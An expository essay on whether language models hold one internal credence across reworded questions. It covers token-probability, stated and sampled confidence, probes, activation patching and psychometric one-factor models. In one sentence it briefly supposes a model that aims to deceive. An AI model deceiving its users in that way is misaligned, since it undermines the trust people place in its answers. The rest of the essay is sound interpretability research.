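# Testing for a shared internal representation behind a language model's confidence across paraphrases

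## Confidence, credence and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next. People who use such models to answer questions want to know how much confidence to place in each answer. Researchers have several ways to get a confidence score from the model, but the score often changes when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

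Suppose that a model is asked about the film *Fight Club*, which David Fincher directed, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.92 after "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?", 0.78 after "Is it true that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and 0.61 after "Was David Fincher the director of *Fight Club*?" These figures are only an illustration, but real models can vary more. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral-123B, an open model from 2024, the same quiz question about the element with the symbol Ti under ten different instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". The model's answer meant the same thing each time, but the probability it gave that the answer was true ranged from 0.01 to 0.84. When asked to state its confidence, it wrote 1 under five of the instructions and 0 under the other five. This case is unusually bad, and most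 scores in the study varied far less. Still, it raises the question of whether a single degree of belief lies behind the varied answers.

### Credence and answer confidence

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and usually write it as a number from 0 to 1. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the numerical counterpart of belief: someone with credence 0.25 in *it will rain today* thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain today. A credence attaches to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, and the three questions about Fincher all concern the same one. So if the model has a credence in that proposition, the credence should stay the same across wordings (paraphrases of the same question or statement).

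Much of the research measures answer confidence, the model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct, rather than its credence in a proposition. The two can differ widely. If a model answers "no" to "Did Sofia Coppola direct *Fight Club*?" with an answer confidence of 0.98, its credence in the proposition that Coppola directed the film is 0.02. Answer confidence can also stay the same across two wordings when the answers contradict each other. If the model has a credence of 0.55 under one wording and answers "yes", but has a credence of 0.45 under another and answers "no", its answer confidence is 0.55 both times.

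*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which requests an integer "based on how likely your answer is to be correct". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise uses the model's confidence in the option it chose, right or wrong. Such results bear on credence only after a further inference, from the model's confidence in its answer to its confidence in the proposition.

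### Why token probabilities are not yet credences

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Each probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that these probabilities are not credences, because they apply to tokens rather than propositions and measure likelihood of appearing in a text rather than strength of belief.

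*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) compares three tasks that a language model might perform with a biased coin that lands heads 60 times in 100. If the task is to continue a text about a toss, the probability of "heads" should match how often writers put "heads" there, which depends on their habits as well as the coin. If the task is to make the best single guess, all the probability should go to "heads", because guessing heads every time gives the fewest errors. If the task is to state the probability of heads, the model should answer 0.6. The same belief about the coin therefore leads to three different token distributions. Wagner and Abend conclude that, short of training a separate estimator, the sound method is to have the model report the probability in its output.

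Hofweber and colleagues try instead to build a credence out of token probabilities. They start from the probability that the model continues "Is it the case that *p*?" with "yes". That comes out too low, since the model may also agree with "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies and call the total *as(p)*, for assent. The total is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that dodge the question, such as a statement that an AI cannot discuss the matter. They therefore add up the denials in the same way, as *ds(p)*, and take the ratio:

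cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The credence is the probability of assent divided by the combined probability of assent and dissent. If assent has a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and everything else 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. For practical work, Hofweber and colleagues suggest counting only "yes" as assent and "no" as dissent. The formula does not force the credences in *p* and in not-*p* to add up to 1. They treat adding up to 1 as a requirement of rationality that a model may fail to meet.

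They acknowledge that the number captures only what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can give answers it doesn't believe. It also presupposes that the model has beliefs, which they doubt for models trained only to predict text.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the same ratio and reject it. Their first objection is that replies like "probably" and "unsure" express an attitude to the proposition just as "yes" does, so leaving them out looks arbitrary, but nobody knows how to merge a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a phrase like "I am quite sure that *p*" mixes agreement with a comment on the speaker's own state, and that a definition of credence should exclude the comment. The second objection, which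 is harder to meet, is that token probabilities change between equivalent questions, and the formula specifies one particular question. Replacing that question with "Is it true that *p*?" may change the credence. The definition gives a single number only because it fixes the wording, which leaves open whether the model's confidence has a common basis across wordings.

### Three measures taken from outputs

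In practice researchers compute confidence from what the model produces in three ways, and all three count as output-derived confidence.

Token probability is the most direct measure. The researcher gives the model a statement or a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of "True". Stated confidence needs only text, since the model writes a number or a label on request. Keeling and Street note that a single such report is partly luck, because a model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities and might have given another number on another draw. Agreement among samples uses that randomness to measure confidence by how often the model repeats an answer. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 separate attempts at "Who directed *Fight Club*?", its confidence in him is about 0.95. If it names him only 40 times, and Tarantino or Coppola the other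 60, its confidence in him is about 0.4.

Agreement among sampled answers depends on settings that have nothing to do with belief, such as the temperature, which divides the model's raw scores for the tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If two candidate answers have scores that differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, as the least arbitrary choice. Even so, a model can repeat a mistake consistently. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to the model DeepSeek Flash. It got nine wrong and repeated four of those wrong answers in all three extra samples.

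Researchers often compare such measures using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. In Meyer and colleagues' small test, stated confidence reached 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, meaning that a random correct answer nearly always had a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one. Agreement among samples reached 0.765. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a rewording halved every confidence score. Equal AUROCs under two wordings therefore do not imply equal credences.

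### Rewording the question and changing the format

An elicitation format is the form in which a researcher asks a model to express its confidence: a number, a verbal label, a bet or a choice to abstain. Changing the format is a different intervention from changing the wording, and a model's confidence may be stable under one but not the other.

Xia and colleagues tested how stable stated confidence is under two kinds of prompt change. When they reworded the instruction to answer, stability was 0.986, where 1 means no change. When they varied the request for confidence, using different number scales, synonyms such as "certainty" and lists of verbal labels, stability fell to 0.913. The score is one minus the average standard deviation, so the average spread grew about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087. Part of that gap comes from the design, because the request for confidence stayed the same in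 the first condition. Neither condition paraphrased the question, which is the change that matters most for a credence in a proposition.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that wider changes of format can remove nearly all agreement in small models from the Qwen2.5 family. One of their formats shows why this is hard to interpret. The model could answer for +1 point if right and −2 if wrong, or pass for 0. With confidence *c*, the average score for answering is *c* − 2(1 − *c*), which is positive only when *c* exceeds two thirds. The choice therefore shows only which side of two thirds the confidence lies on, and a model that applies the scoring rule badly will pass at the wrong moments whatever its credence. So a mismatch between formats may arise when the model converts its credence into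 a response.

Stated confidence that stays the same across wordings can be just as misleading. Of the 15,000 numerical reports that Ghosh and colleagues collected, 13,121 were 90 or higher. A model that wrote "95" after every question would pass any test of consistency across rewordings without having a credence in anything. Xia and colleagues report a similar case, in which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stated 0.95 under all ten instructions for a chemistry question while its probability for "True" jumped between 0 and 1.

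### Activations, probes and interventions

If outputs can mislead in both directions, it makes sense to examine the computation that produces them. A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, with each layer computing a new vector for every token position, drawing on the vectors at other positions. The model computes its token probabilities from the last layer's vectors. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and they change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed by training. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode a standing belief in its weights and a currently active belief in its activations. If so, a credence that influences a particular answer should be represented in the activations.

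A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations without changing the model. The usual linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum *s* through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With activations of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a constant of −0.8, the sum is 1.0 and the probe's output is 0.73. Real probes use far longer vectors. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and moving along it raises or lowers the output. If a probe fitted on one wording also works on another, researchers say it transfers.

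What a probe measures depends on the examples used to fit it and on when the activations are recorded. Xia and colleagues tested a probe that uses the activations at the last token of the question to predict whether the model will answer correctly, so it targets answer confidence, not credence. After discovering that an earlier version of their code kept recording during the answer, Ghosh and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything.

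Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, a classifier that used only the words of the question did about as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's output changes.

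Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another run. Suppose a vector from a run on one wording is inserted into a run on a paraphrase. If the model's confidence then changes to match its confidence on the first wording, the vector carries something the confidence depends on.

Steering adds a direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations while the model runs. If the model's confidence rises and falls with the strength, the direction influences confidence, though it may also influence other things.

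### Realism and instrumentalism

How much this matters depends on what it means to say that the model has a credence. A realist means that an internal state causes the answers, so that 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61 are three distorted readings of that state. An instrumentalist means only that a single number summarises and predicts the answers well, as an average temperature summarises a country's weather without being located anywhere in the country. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes a similar division among theories of belief, some of which are based on internal representations and others on behaviour.

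Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to models are generally making the realist claim, because they hope to learn how the model works and a summary of its behaviour would not tell them. Keeling and Street find the claim plausible but the evidence for it inconclusive. Researchers can also work without deciding whether it is true. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) fit one hidden number to a model's answers and ask only how well it predicts them.

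An instrumentalist and a realist can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model has a separate mechanism for each of the three wordings, all shaped by the same training text. Its answers would tend to rise and fall together from one film to the next, and a single number might predict them well enough to satisfy an instrumentalist. A realist would say the model has no shared credence, but could find that out only from the activations.

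## What one shared credence would predict

If one internal state causes a model's confidence under every wording, the answers should vary together in a particular way, and changing that state should change all of them. Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from answers to many test items, and they have worked out what such an inference requires. Their methods apply to language models if questions replace the people tested and wordings replace the test items.

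### The one-factor model

The simplest model of this kind goes back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904. It has a single unobserved variable, or factor, behind all the answers. For question *i* under wording *j*, the equation is:

y_ij = a_j + b_j z_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is the model's confidence that the proposition is true, in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and has no upper or lower limit. The three probabilities for the Fincher question, 0.92, 0.78 and 0.61, become 2.44, 1.27 and 0.45. The latent variable z_i has a subscript only for the question, because the credence is supposed to be the same under every wording. The constant a_j is the general lean of wording j towards "yes" or "no". The loading b_j is how strongly confidence under that wording responds to z, and e_ij covers everything else that affects confidence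 on question i under wording j.

A shared credence therefore allows confidence to differ between wordings. If a wording has a small loading, its answers change little as the credence changes, and if it has a negative constant, its answers are lower. The shared-credence model restricts how answers to the different wordings vary together from question to question.

The scale of z is arbitrary, since doubling every z and halving every loading leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers usually give z a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A z of 0 then means average for this set of questions, not a credence of 0.5. Converting z to a credence requires a further assumption about how the two scales are related.

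The main restriction is local independence, which means that among questions with the same z, the answers under different wordings are unrelated. If two wordings still rise and fall together among those questions, something other than z connects them. Under local independence, the covariance of two wordings, a measure of how far they vary together, is simply the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the covariances are:

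| | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Wording 2 | | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Wording 3 | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to split four wordings into two pairs. Multiplying the covariances of the two pairs gives the same result each time:

0.72 × 0.30 = 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the equality holds whatever the loadings are. It fails if wordings 1 and 2 share another influence, such as the word "true", whose effect on the model varies from question to question. If that raised their covariance from 0.72 to 0.82, the first product would be 0.246 while the other two stayed at 0.216. The test needs at least four wordings, because three wordings give only three covariances, which three loadings can usually reproduce exactly.

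The equation also predicts that raising z by 1 will raise the log-odds by 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 under the four wordings. If the probability starts at 0.5 under all four, it rises to 0.71, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.62.

Comparing groups of questions also requires the constants and loadings to be the same in each group, which psychologists call measurement invariance. If "Is it true that" had a loading of 0.8 for questions about films and 0.2 for questions about chemistry, a small spread of confidence on the chemistry questions might come from the wording rather than the model's credences.

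### A cause of the answers or an average of them

A variable that summarises a set of answers can either cause those answers or be computed from them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the two kinds with dominance and socioeconomic status. On the usual view, dominance causes people to agree with "I would make a good military leader". Researchers instead compute socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status. Psychologists call the dominance model reflective and the status model formative.

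The average of the three log-odds for the Fincher question is 1.39, or a probability of 0.80. Suppose adding a phrase to the third wording makes the model sound surer and raises the probability under that wording from 0.61 to 0.90. The average then rises to 0.88, although the probabilities under the other two wordings haven't changed. If 0.80 were instead a credence that caused the answers, a change that affected only one answer would not change it.

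Statistics computed from the answers cannot show which kind of variable z is. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, explain that a factor can be a cause of the answers or merely the variation they share, and that the equations are the same in both cases. They still favour the causal reading when the aim is to measure something. A factor model keeps the shared variation and treats the rest as error, which makes sense if one cause produced the shared part, but not if the factor is only a summary of the answers. Their example is a measure of healthy eating based on questions about vegetables and sugar. Someone may eat vegetables because they have a large garden and avoid sugar because they had strict parents, and both habits count towards a healthy diet even though their causes differ.

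Borsboom and colleagues go further and argue that using latent variables makes little sense without realism. If a latent variable were only a score computed from certain items, every set of items would define a different variable. Wordings 1 and 2 would measure one credence, wordings 2 and 3 would measure another, and nobody could ask whether all three measured the same thing. Their other main argument is that researchers who estimate a person's position on a latent variable accept that the estimate may be wrong, and it can be wrong only if there is a true position. Likewise, anyone who says that 0.61 understates the model's credence assumes that the model has one, whereas an instrumentalist can say only that 0.61 is lower than the summary.

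This argument is about what researchers commit themselves to when they use such models, and it does not show that the variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues allow that an opponent might make sense of the practice in another way. The argument also does not count against using the summary only to predict answers, a use that van Bork and colleagues accept too.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A one-factor model can fit well even when the factor represents nothing. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration by Wood in which people's coin tosses counted as answers to test items. The results agreed perfectly with the Rasch model, a standard one-variable model in educational testing, although no ability influenced the tosses.

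A more serious worry is that a model might have a separate mechanism for each wording. Suppose it has four records of who directed which film, one for each wording, and training made each record stronger for films that many writers discuss. The amount of discussion then plays the role of z. If the records respond to it with strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and their errors are unrelated, the three products again equal 0.216. The records do have a common cause, but it is in the training text, and changing one record in the trained model would not affect the other three.

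Question difficulty has the same effect on answer confidence. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy and half are hard, and under each of two wordings the log-odds average 3 for the easy questions and 1 for the hard ones. If each wording also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each question's log-odds, the correlation between the wordings is 0.8 across the whole set but 0 within each half. Comparing questions of equal difficulty removes this confound, but it also discards some of the variation that a shared credence would produce, because a real credence would also depend on how hard a question is.

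With credences in propositions, truth can be the confound. If half the statements in a set are true and half are false, any two mechanisms that tend to get them right will agree. Other properties may be confounds too. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the statements researchers use for testing have to be clear and well settled, so the true ones are also mostly easy to check online, believed by most Westerners and accepted by scientists. A factor might represent any of these properties.

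The answers might also influence each other. Van Bork and colleagues note that four variables that affect one another can fit a one-factor model without any common cause. Researchers can rule out this influence for a language model by putting each wording in a new conversation. If they ask all four wordings in the same conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and repeat them.

A subtler problem is that two factors can look like one because they have influenced each other in the past. VanderWeele and Batty (2020), in *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects*, proved that under certain conditions this eventually happens when researchers measure everything at a single time. For example, suppose two quantities each keep 0.8 of their own value at every step and add 0.2 of the other's. The gap between them shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size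 each time, so less than 1% of it is left after ten steps. The proof assumes that new disturbances die away, which may not always be true. VanderWeele and Batty apply it to anxiety and depression, which could be distinct conditions even though a single factor fits the questionnaires. Similarly, if training had gradually pulled two stores of belief in a language model into agreement, they would be hard to distinguish from a single store.

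A good fit also doesn't show that z comes in degrees. Borsboom and colleagues cite Bartholomew's result that a statistical model with one continuous factor can produce the same means, variances and covariances as one with two discrete types. A language model that only sorted propositions into "believed" and "not believed" could therefore match the table of covariances above as well as one with graded credences.

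### Differences between questions and causes within a run

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model fitted to many people can explain only why people differ. It can support the claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in test scores, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answer to a particular item. They describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules and realises that each number is the sum of the previous two. General intelligence is not a step in this process.

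They also report simulations by Molenaar and others in which some people had an internal structure with one factor and others had two or more. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well, even when most people had a different structure from the model's. Applying the same model within each person therefore requires a separate assumption.

Weinberger disputed part of this in 2015, and *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) summarises the objection. The objection relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which explains causes in terms of what would happen if someone set them to different values. On that theory, a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, which Weinberger takes to mean in at least one person. Anyone who says that differences in intelligence cause differences in scores must then accept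 that changing John's intelligence would change his scores.

Borsboom replies that a position on a latent variable is only a position relative to other people. Suppose John scores 1, and the population's average then rises from 0 to 1 while its spread stays the same. John's score falls to 0, though John himself has not changed. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali could have missed first place in the 2014 Tour de France by riding more slowly or because someone else rode faster. Borsboom finds this interpretation of the models unsatisfying and claims only that it is logically possible.

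A realist about credence cannot use that reply. The realist claims that a state inside the language model caused this answer in this run. Adding a thousand easier questions to the dataset would lower this question's relative position without changing the run, so the realist needs a cause of the kind Weinberger describes. Covariation across questions does not establish such a cause. A factor model fitted to a thousand trivia questions may explain why confidence is higher for *Fight Club* than for an obscure film, even if the run on *Fight Club* contains no variable that corresponds to z.

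Researchers who study language models have an advantage over psychologists. To test whether a measurement model holds within one person, psychologists would have to repeat the same items and wipe the person's memory in between, which is why Borsboom and colleagues regard the assumption as untestable. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model starts every new conversation in the same state, and that researchers can inspect and change its activations.

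### Testing the causal reading from outputs

A language model's outputs can provide evidence against a shared cause even without an examination of its internals. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, call a latent factor model "structural" if all other variables are related to the answers only through the latent variable. They proved that such a model restricts how the answers can relate to any other variable.

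The reasoning is short. Let *Z* be some other variable, such as whether the prompt includes a passage about the film. If *Z* is related to the answers only through z, the average confidence under wording *j* differs between the two conditions by b_j times the difference in average z. Dividing by the loading must therefore give the same number for every wording:

(change under wording *j*) / b_j = (change under wording *k*) / b_k

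With the loadings from the example, a passage that raises the log-odds by 1.8 under wording 1 must raise them by 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0 under wordings 2, 3 and 4. If it has no effect under wording 4, the structural model is false, even if the one-factor model fitted the covariances well.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely cited questionnaire with five items. A single factor accounts for much of the variation in its answers. On four of the items, people with high scores were between 0.72 and 0.85 times as likely to die within four years as people with low scores. On the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was 0.98, or practically no difference. In data from 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural model, in which a single underlying satisfaction explains how the answers relate to mortality,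 with a p-value of about 1 in 100 billion.

A second version of the test avoids estimating the loadings and can work with only two wordings, provided that *Z* has at least three levels, such as no evidence, weak evidence and strong evidence. If weak evidence raises the log-odds by 0.9 under one wording and 0.8 under another, then strong evidence that raises them by 1.8 under the first wording must raise them by 1.6 under the second.

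The test can reject the structural model even if a shared credence has most of the influence. For example, a passage that contains the sentence "It is true that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" might give an extra boost to the question that begins "Is it true that", simply because the words match. Passing the test does not prove that there is a shared credence, since separate mechanisms that read the same passage might respond in the right proportions. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt accept this, but suggest that passing many such tests with many different variables would be some reason to trust the structural model. Such tests are easy to run on a language model, because researchers can put almost anything into the prompt.

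### Four conditions for an internal belief

The usual way to measure how strongly people believe something is to offer them bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief.

The first condition is accuracy, which means that what a probe reads from the activations should be mostly right about claims on which the model ought to have true beliefs. If the representation is meant to be a credence, researchers should grade it with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Probes trained on labelled true and false statements test this condition, but high accuracy can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained on statements without negations.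 On common facts, its accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence is the condition that bears most directly on paraphrases. The probe's reading should stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, as with "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Readings should also obey the rules of probability, so that a high credence in a claim goes with a low one in its negation, and this should extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence by applying a probe to wordings it was not fitted to. They don't need to know the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, so the credences in those two claims should add up to one. But coherence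 is a weak condition on its own, because a probe that tracked whether most Westerners believe a claim would also give fairly coherent readings.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers, so the test is whether a method transfers between topics. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail, even if researchers could correct for the switch. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different directions even for affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard the condition as partly practical and expect that better methods may find uniformity where simple probes do not.

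The remaining condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it decides what to output. Only an intervention can test this properly. For example, a model might have to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it picks the newspaper instead of the umbrella, the representation guided the choice. Beliefs are harder to test this way than grammar because their effect depends on what the model is trying to do, and a model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs.

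A representation could meet all four conditions without being a single shared credence. The model could have four separate records that lie along the same direction and produce the same probe reading, with each guiding the answers under only one wording. Showing that they are one record would require an intervention under one wording that also changes the answers under the others.

### Whether current methods track credences

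Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, and that such credences are plausible but unproven. To defend the literal reading, they reject the idea that "credence" is just shorthand for a well-calibrated probability elicited from a model. Researchers often say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence is distinct from the number it gives.

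One argument that language models have credences is that credences would explain abilities such as finding a way through a simulated space by typing "move left" and "move right". Keeling and Street reply that statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. They give more weight to probes that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but doubt that this evidence is conclusive. If a model had something like desires, and they happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could predict truth from those desires. And even if a probe did detect a belief, the belief might not come in degrees, in which case it would not be a credence.

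The third claim is that even if credences exist, current methods may fail to track them, so most of the reported numbers could be wrong. Keeling and Street find no known mechanism that would make any of the three output-derived measures reliably reflect a credence. They briefly consider whether pooling answers across wordings could solve the problem of wording, but reply that someone would first have to explain why the pooled figure should reflect the credence. The one-factor model would explain this, but only if z causes the answers. If z is merely an average, pooling makes the number steadier but no closer to a credence.

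This doubt also limits what a negative result from outputs can show. If none of the three measures tracks credences, a model's answers could fail every test of the one-factor model even if its credence were perfectly stable.

### The rival hypotheses

The most ambitious hypothesis is that the model stores one credence in each proposition and retrieves it whatever the wording. The wording then affects only how the model converts that credence into an answer. Alternatively, the model may store separate records of the same fact and draw on different records for different wordings.

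A third hypothesis is that the model stores no credence but builds a new estimate for each prompt. It might retrieve the facts that Fincher directed *Seven*, that *Fight Club* has a similar style and that "Fincher" and "Fight Club" often occur together, and combine these into a degree of confidence. A different wording might lead it to retrieve different facts. The last possibility is that the model has no credence, and its confidence comes from features such as how familiar the phrasing is.

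| Hypothesis | Answers across many questions | Internal reading for one proposition | Effect of changing the internal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored credence | One factor explains the covariation, and evidence shifts all wordings in proportion to their loadings | The same value under every wording | Changing the stored value shifts every wording in proportion to its loading |
| Several stores | One factor may fit, or wordings that share a store may form clusters | Separate values, perhaps along different directions | Changing one store shifts only the wordings that draw on it |
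| A fresh estimate for each prompt | One factor fits roughly, because most wordings bring similar facts to mind | Possibly one direction, but with values that change with the wording | Changing the estimate shifts confidence in that run, but there is no stored credence to change |
| No credence | Covariation follows familiarity or difficulty | No value that follows the proposition through rewording and negation | No consistent effect on confidence in the proposition |

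The model's answers alone do little to distinguish these hypotheses, though negation can show that the model lacks a credence. If "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" has log-odds of 2.44, its negation should have log-odds of −2.44, or a probability of 0.08. A model that responds only to familiar names might give both statements a high probability.

One stored credence and a fresh estimate are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases a single variable may control confidence in each run. They differ in where the disagreement between wordings begins. With a stored credence, the internal value is the same for all three Fincher questions, and the gap between 0.92 and 0.61 arises later, as the model turns that value into an answer. With a fresh estimate, the internal value already differs between wordings. Swapping the value between two runs should therefore transfer the difference in confidence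 if the estimates are fresh, but change nothing if the credence is stored. A fresh estimate could still provide a common mediator, a single variable through which the question's content affects confidence under every wording, even though its value varies.

Different hypotheses may also hold for different propositions. A model might have a stored credence about who directed a famous film, work out an estimate for an obscure one, and respond only to familiar phrasing for a title it has never encountered. A belief can be imprecise or fragmented, which would make the rows of the table harder to distinguish. A single factor fitted to all the questions would average over these cases, much as Molenaar's one- and two-factor models averaged over people with different structures.

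## Whether one number predicts a model's answers to many prompts

A model's outputs can show how closely its confidence agrees across prompts, but not what causes that confidence. Two studies from 2026 measured this agreement and reached opposite results. Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden number predicts capable models' answers to 16 different prompts, while Ghosh and colleagues found that three ways of asking small models for their confidence gave almost unrelated scores.

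### Sixteen prompts about one unknown

Smolin and Wilder chose questions for which the prompt supplies the evidence. The questions cover three domains, with 500 cases in each. In one, a model reads a patient's age, medical history and habits, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. The third domain is survey experiments, where the unknown is whether the average response was higher under condition A than under condition B.

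Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case, and every prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, as one of five probability ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no guidance, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three framings each. For example, the three framings of one problem told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, or to consider a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. In all three, the right choice is "yes" when the probability exceeds 20%.

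The hidden number z_i lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief about case *i*. For a yes-or-no decision under prompt *j*, the equation is:

logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j logit(z_i)

Here "logit" means log-odds. This is the one-factor model again, with α_j as the prompt's general lean towards "yes" and β_j as its loading, which must be positive. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, the language model recommends screening 10% of the time when z is 0.10, half the time when z is 0.25 and 90% of the time when z is 0.50. The equation for the stated probability instead treats the stated number as a random draw from a distribution whose average is z_i. This puts z on a probability scale, assuming the language model's stated numbers match its own belief on average.

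Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored 0.8 to 0.95, and z accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

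In all 27 combinations of model and domain, predictions barely changed when Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number or let the curves between z and the answers bend more freely. The second number should have improved the predictions if some cases had made a model cautious about bets but not about screening. This test would not detect a dislike of bets that was equally strong in every case, because α_j would absorb it.

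### Predicting prompts the observer has not seen

With a separate α and β for each prompt, the statistical model can adapt to whatever the language model does. A harder test is to predict answers to a framing that played no part in the fitting. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate values with one α and one β for all framings, and used the threshold τ_j that each prompt implies:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(z_i) − logit(τ_j)]

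They fitted this equation to two framings and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with domains. Finally, they changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and the equation explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the thresholds at which models switched from "no" to "yes". GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined in detail, switched near the threshold each prompt specified. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the framing, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice without one. A model that puts an event at 60% and then refuses favourable odds on it may therefore hold a consistent belief but convert it badly into a decision. Smolin and Wilder point out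 that it might also be risk-averse.

The stated probability alone did almost as well as all the other answers together. For the best models, it provided over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. One of Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence was that a single report is partly luck. This result weakens that doubt, at least for capable models that reason before they answer.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a check from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026). If a belief contains all the information about the outcome that influences a choice, then knowing the choice as well as the belief should not improve predictions of the outcome. Suppose that z is 0.2 for a group of patients, and the disease is more common among those the model chose to screen than among the rest. The model must have used information about the patients that z leaves out.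 For highly capable models, this leftover information was small, averaging less than 5% when measured relative to how common the outcome was.

### A belief of the model or of one conversation

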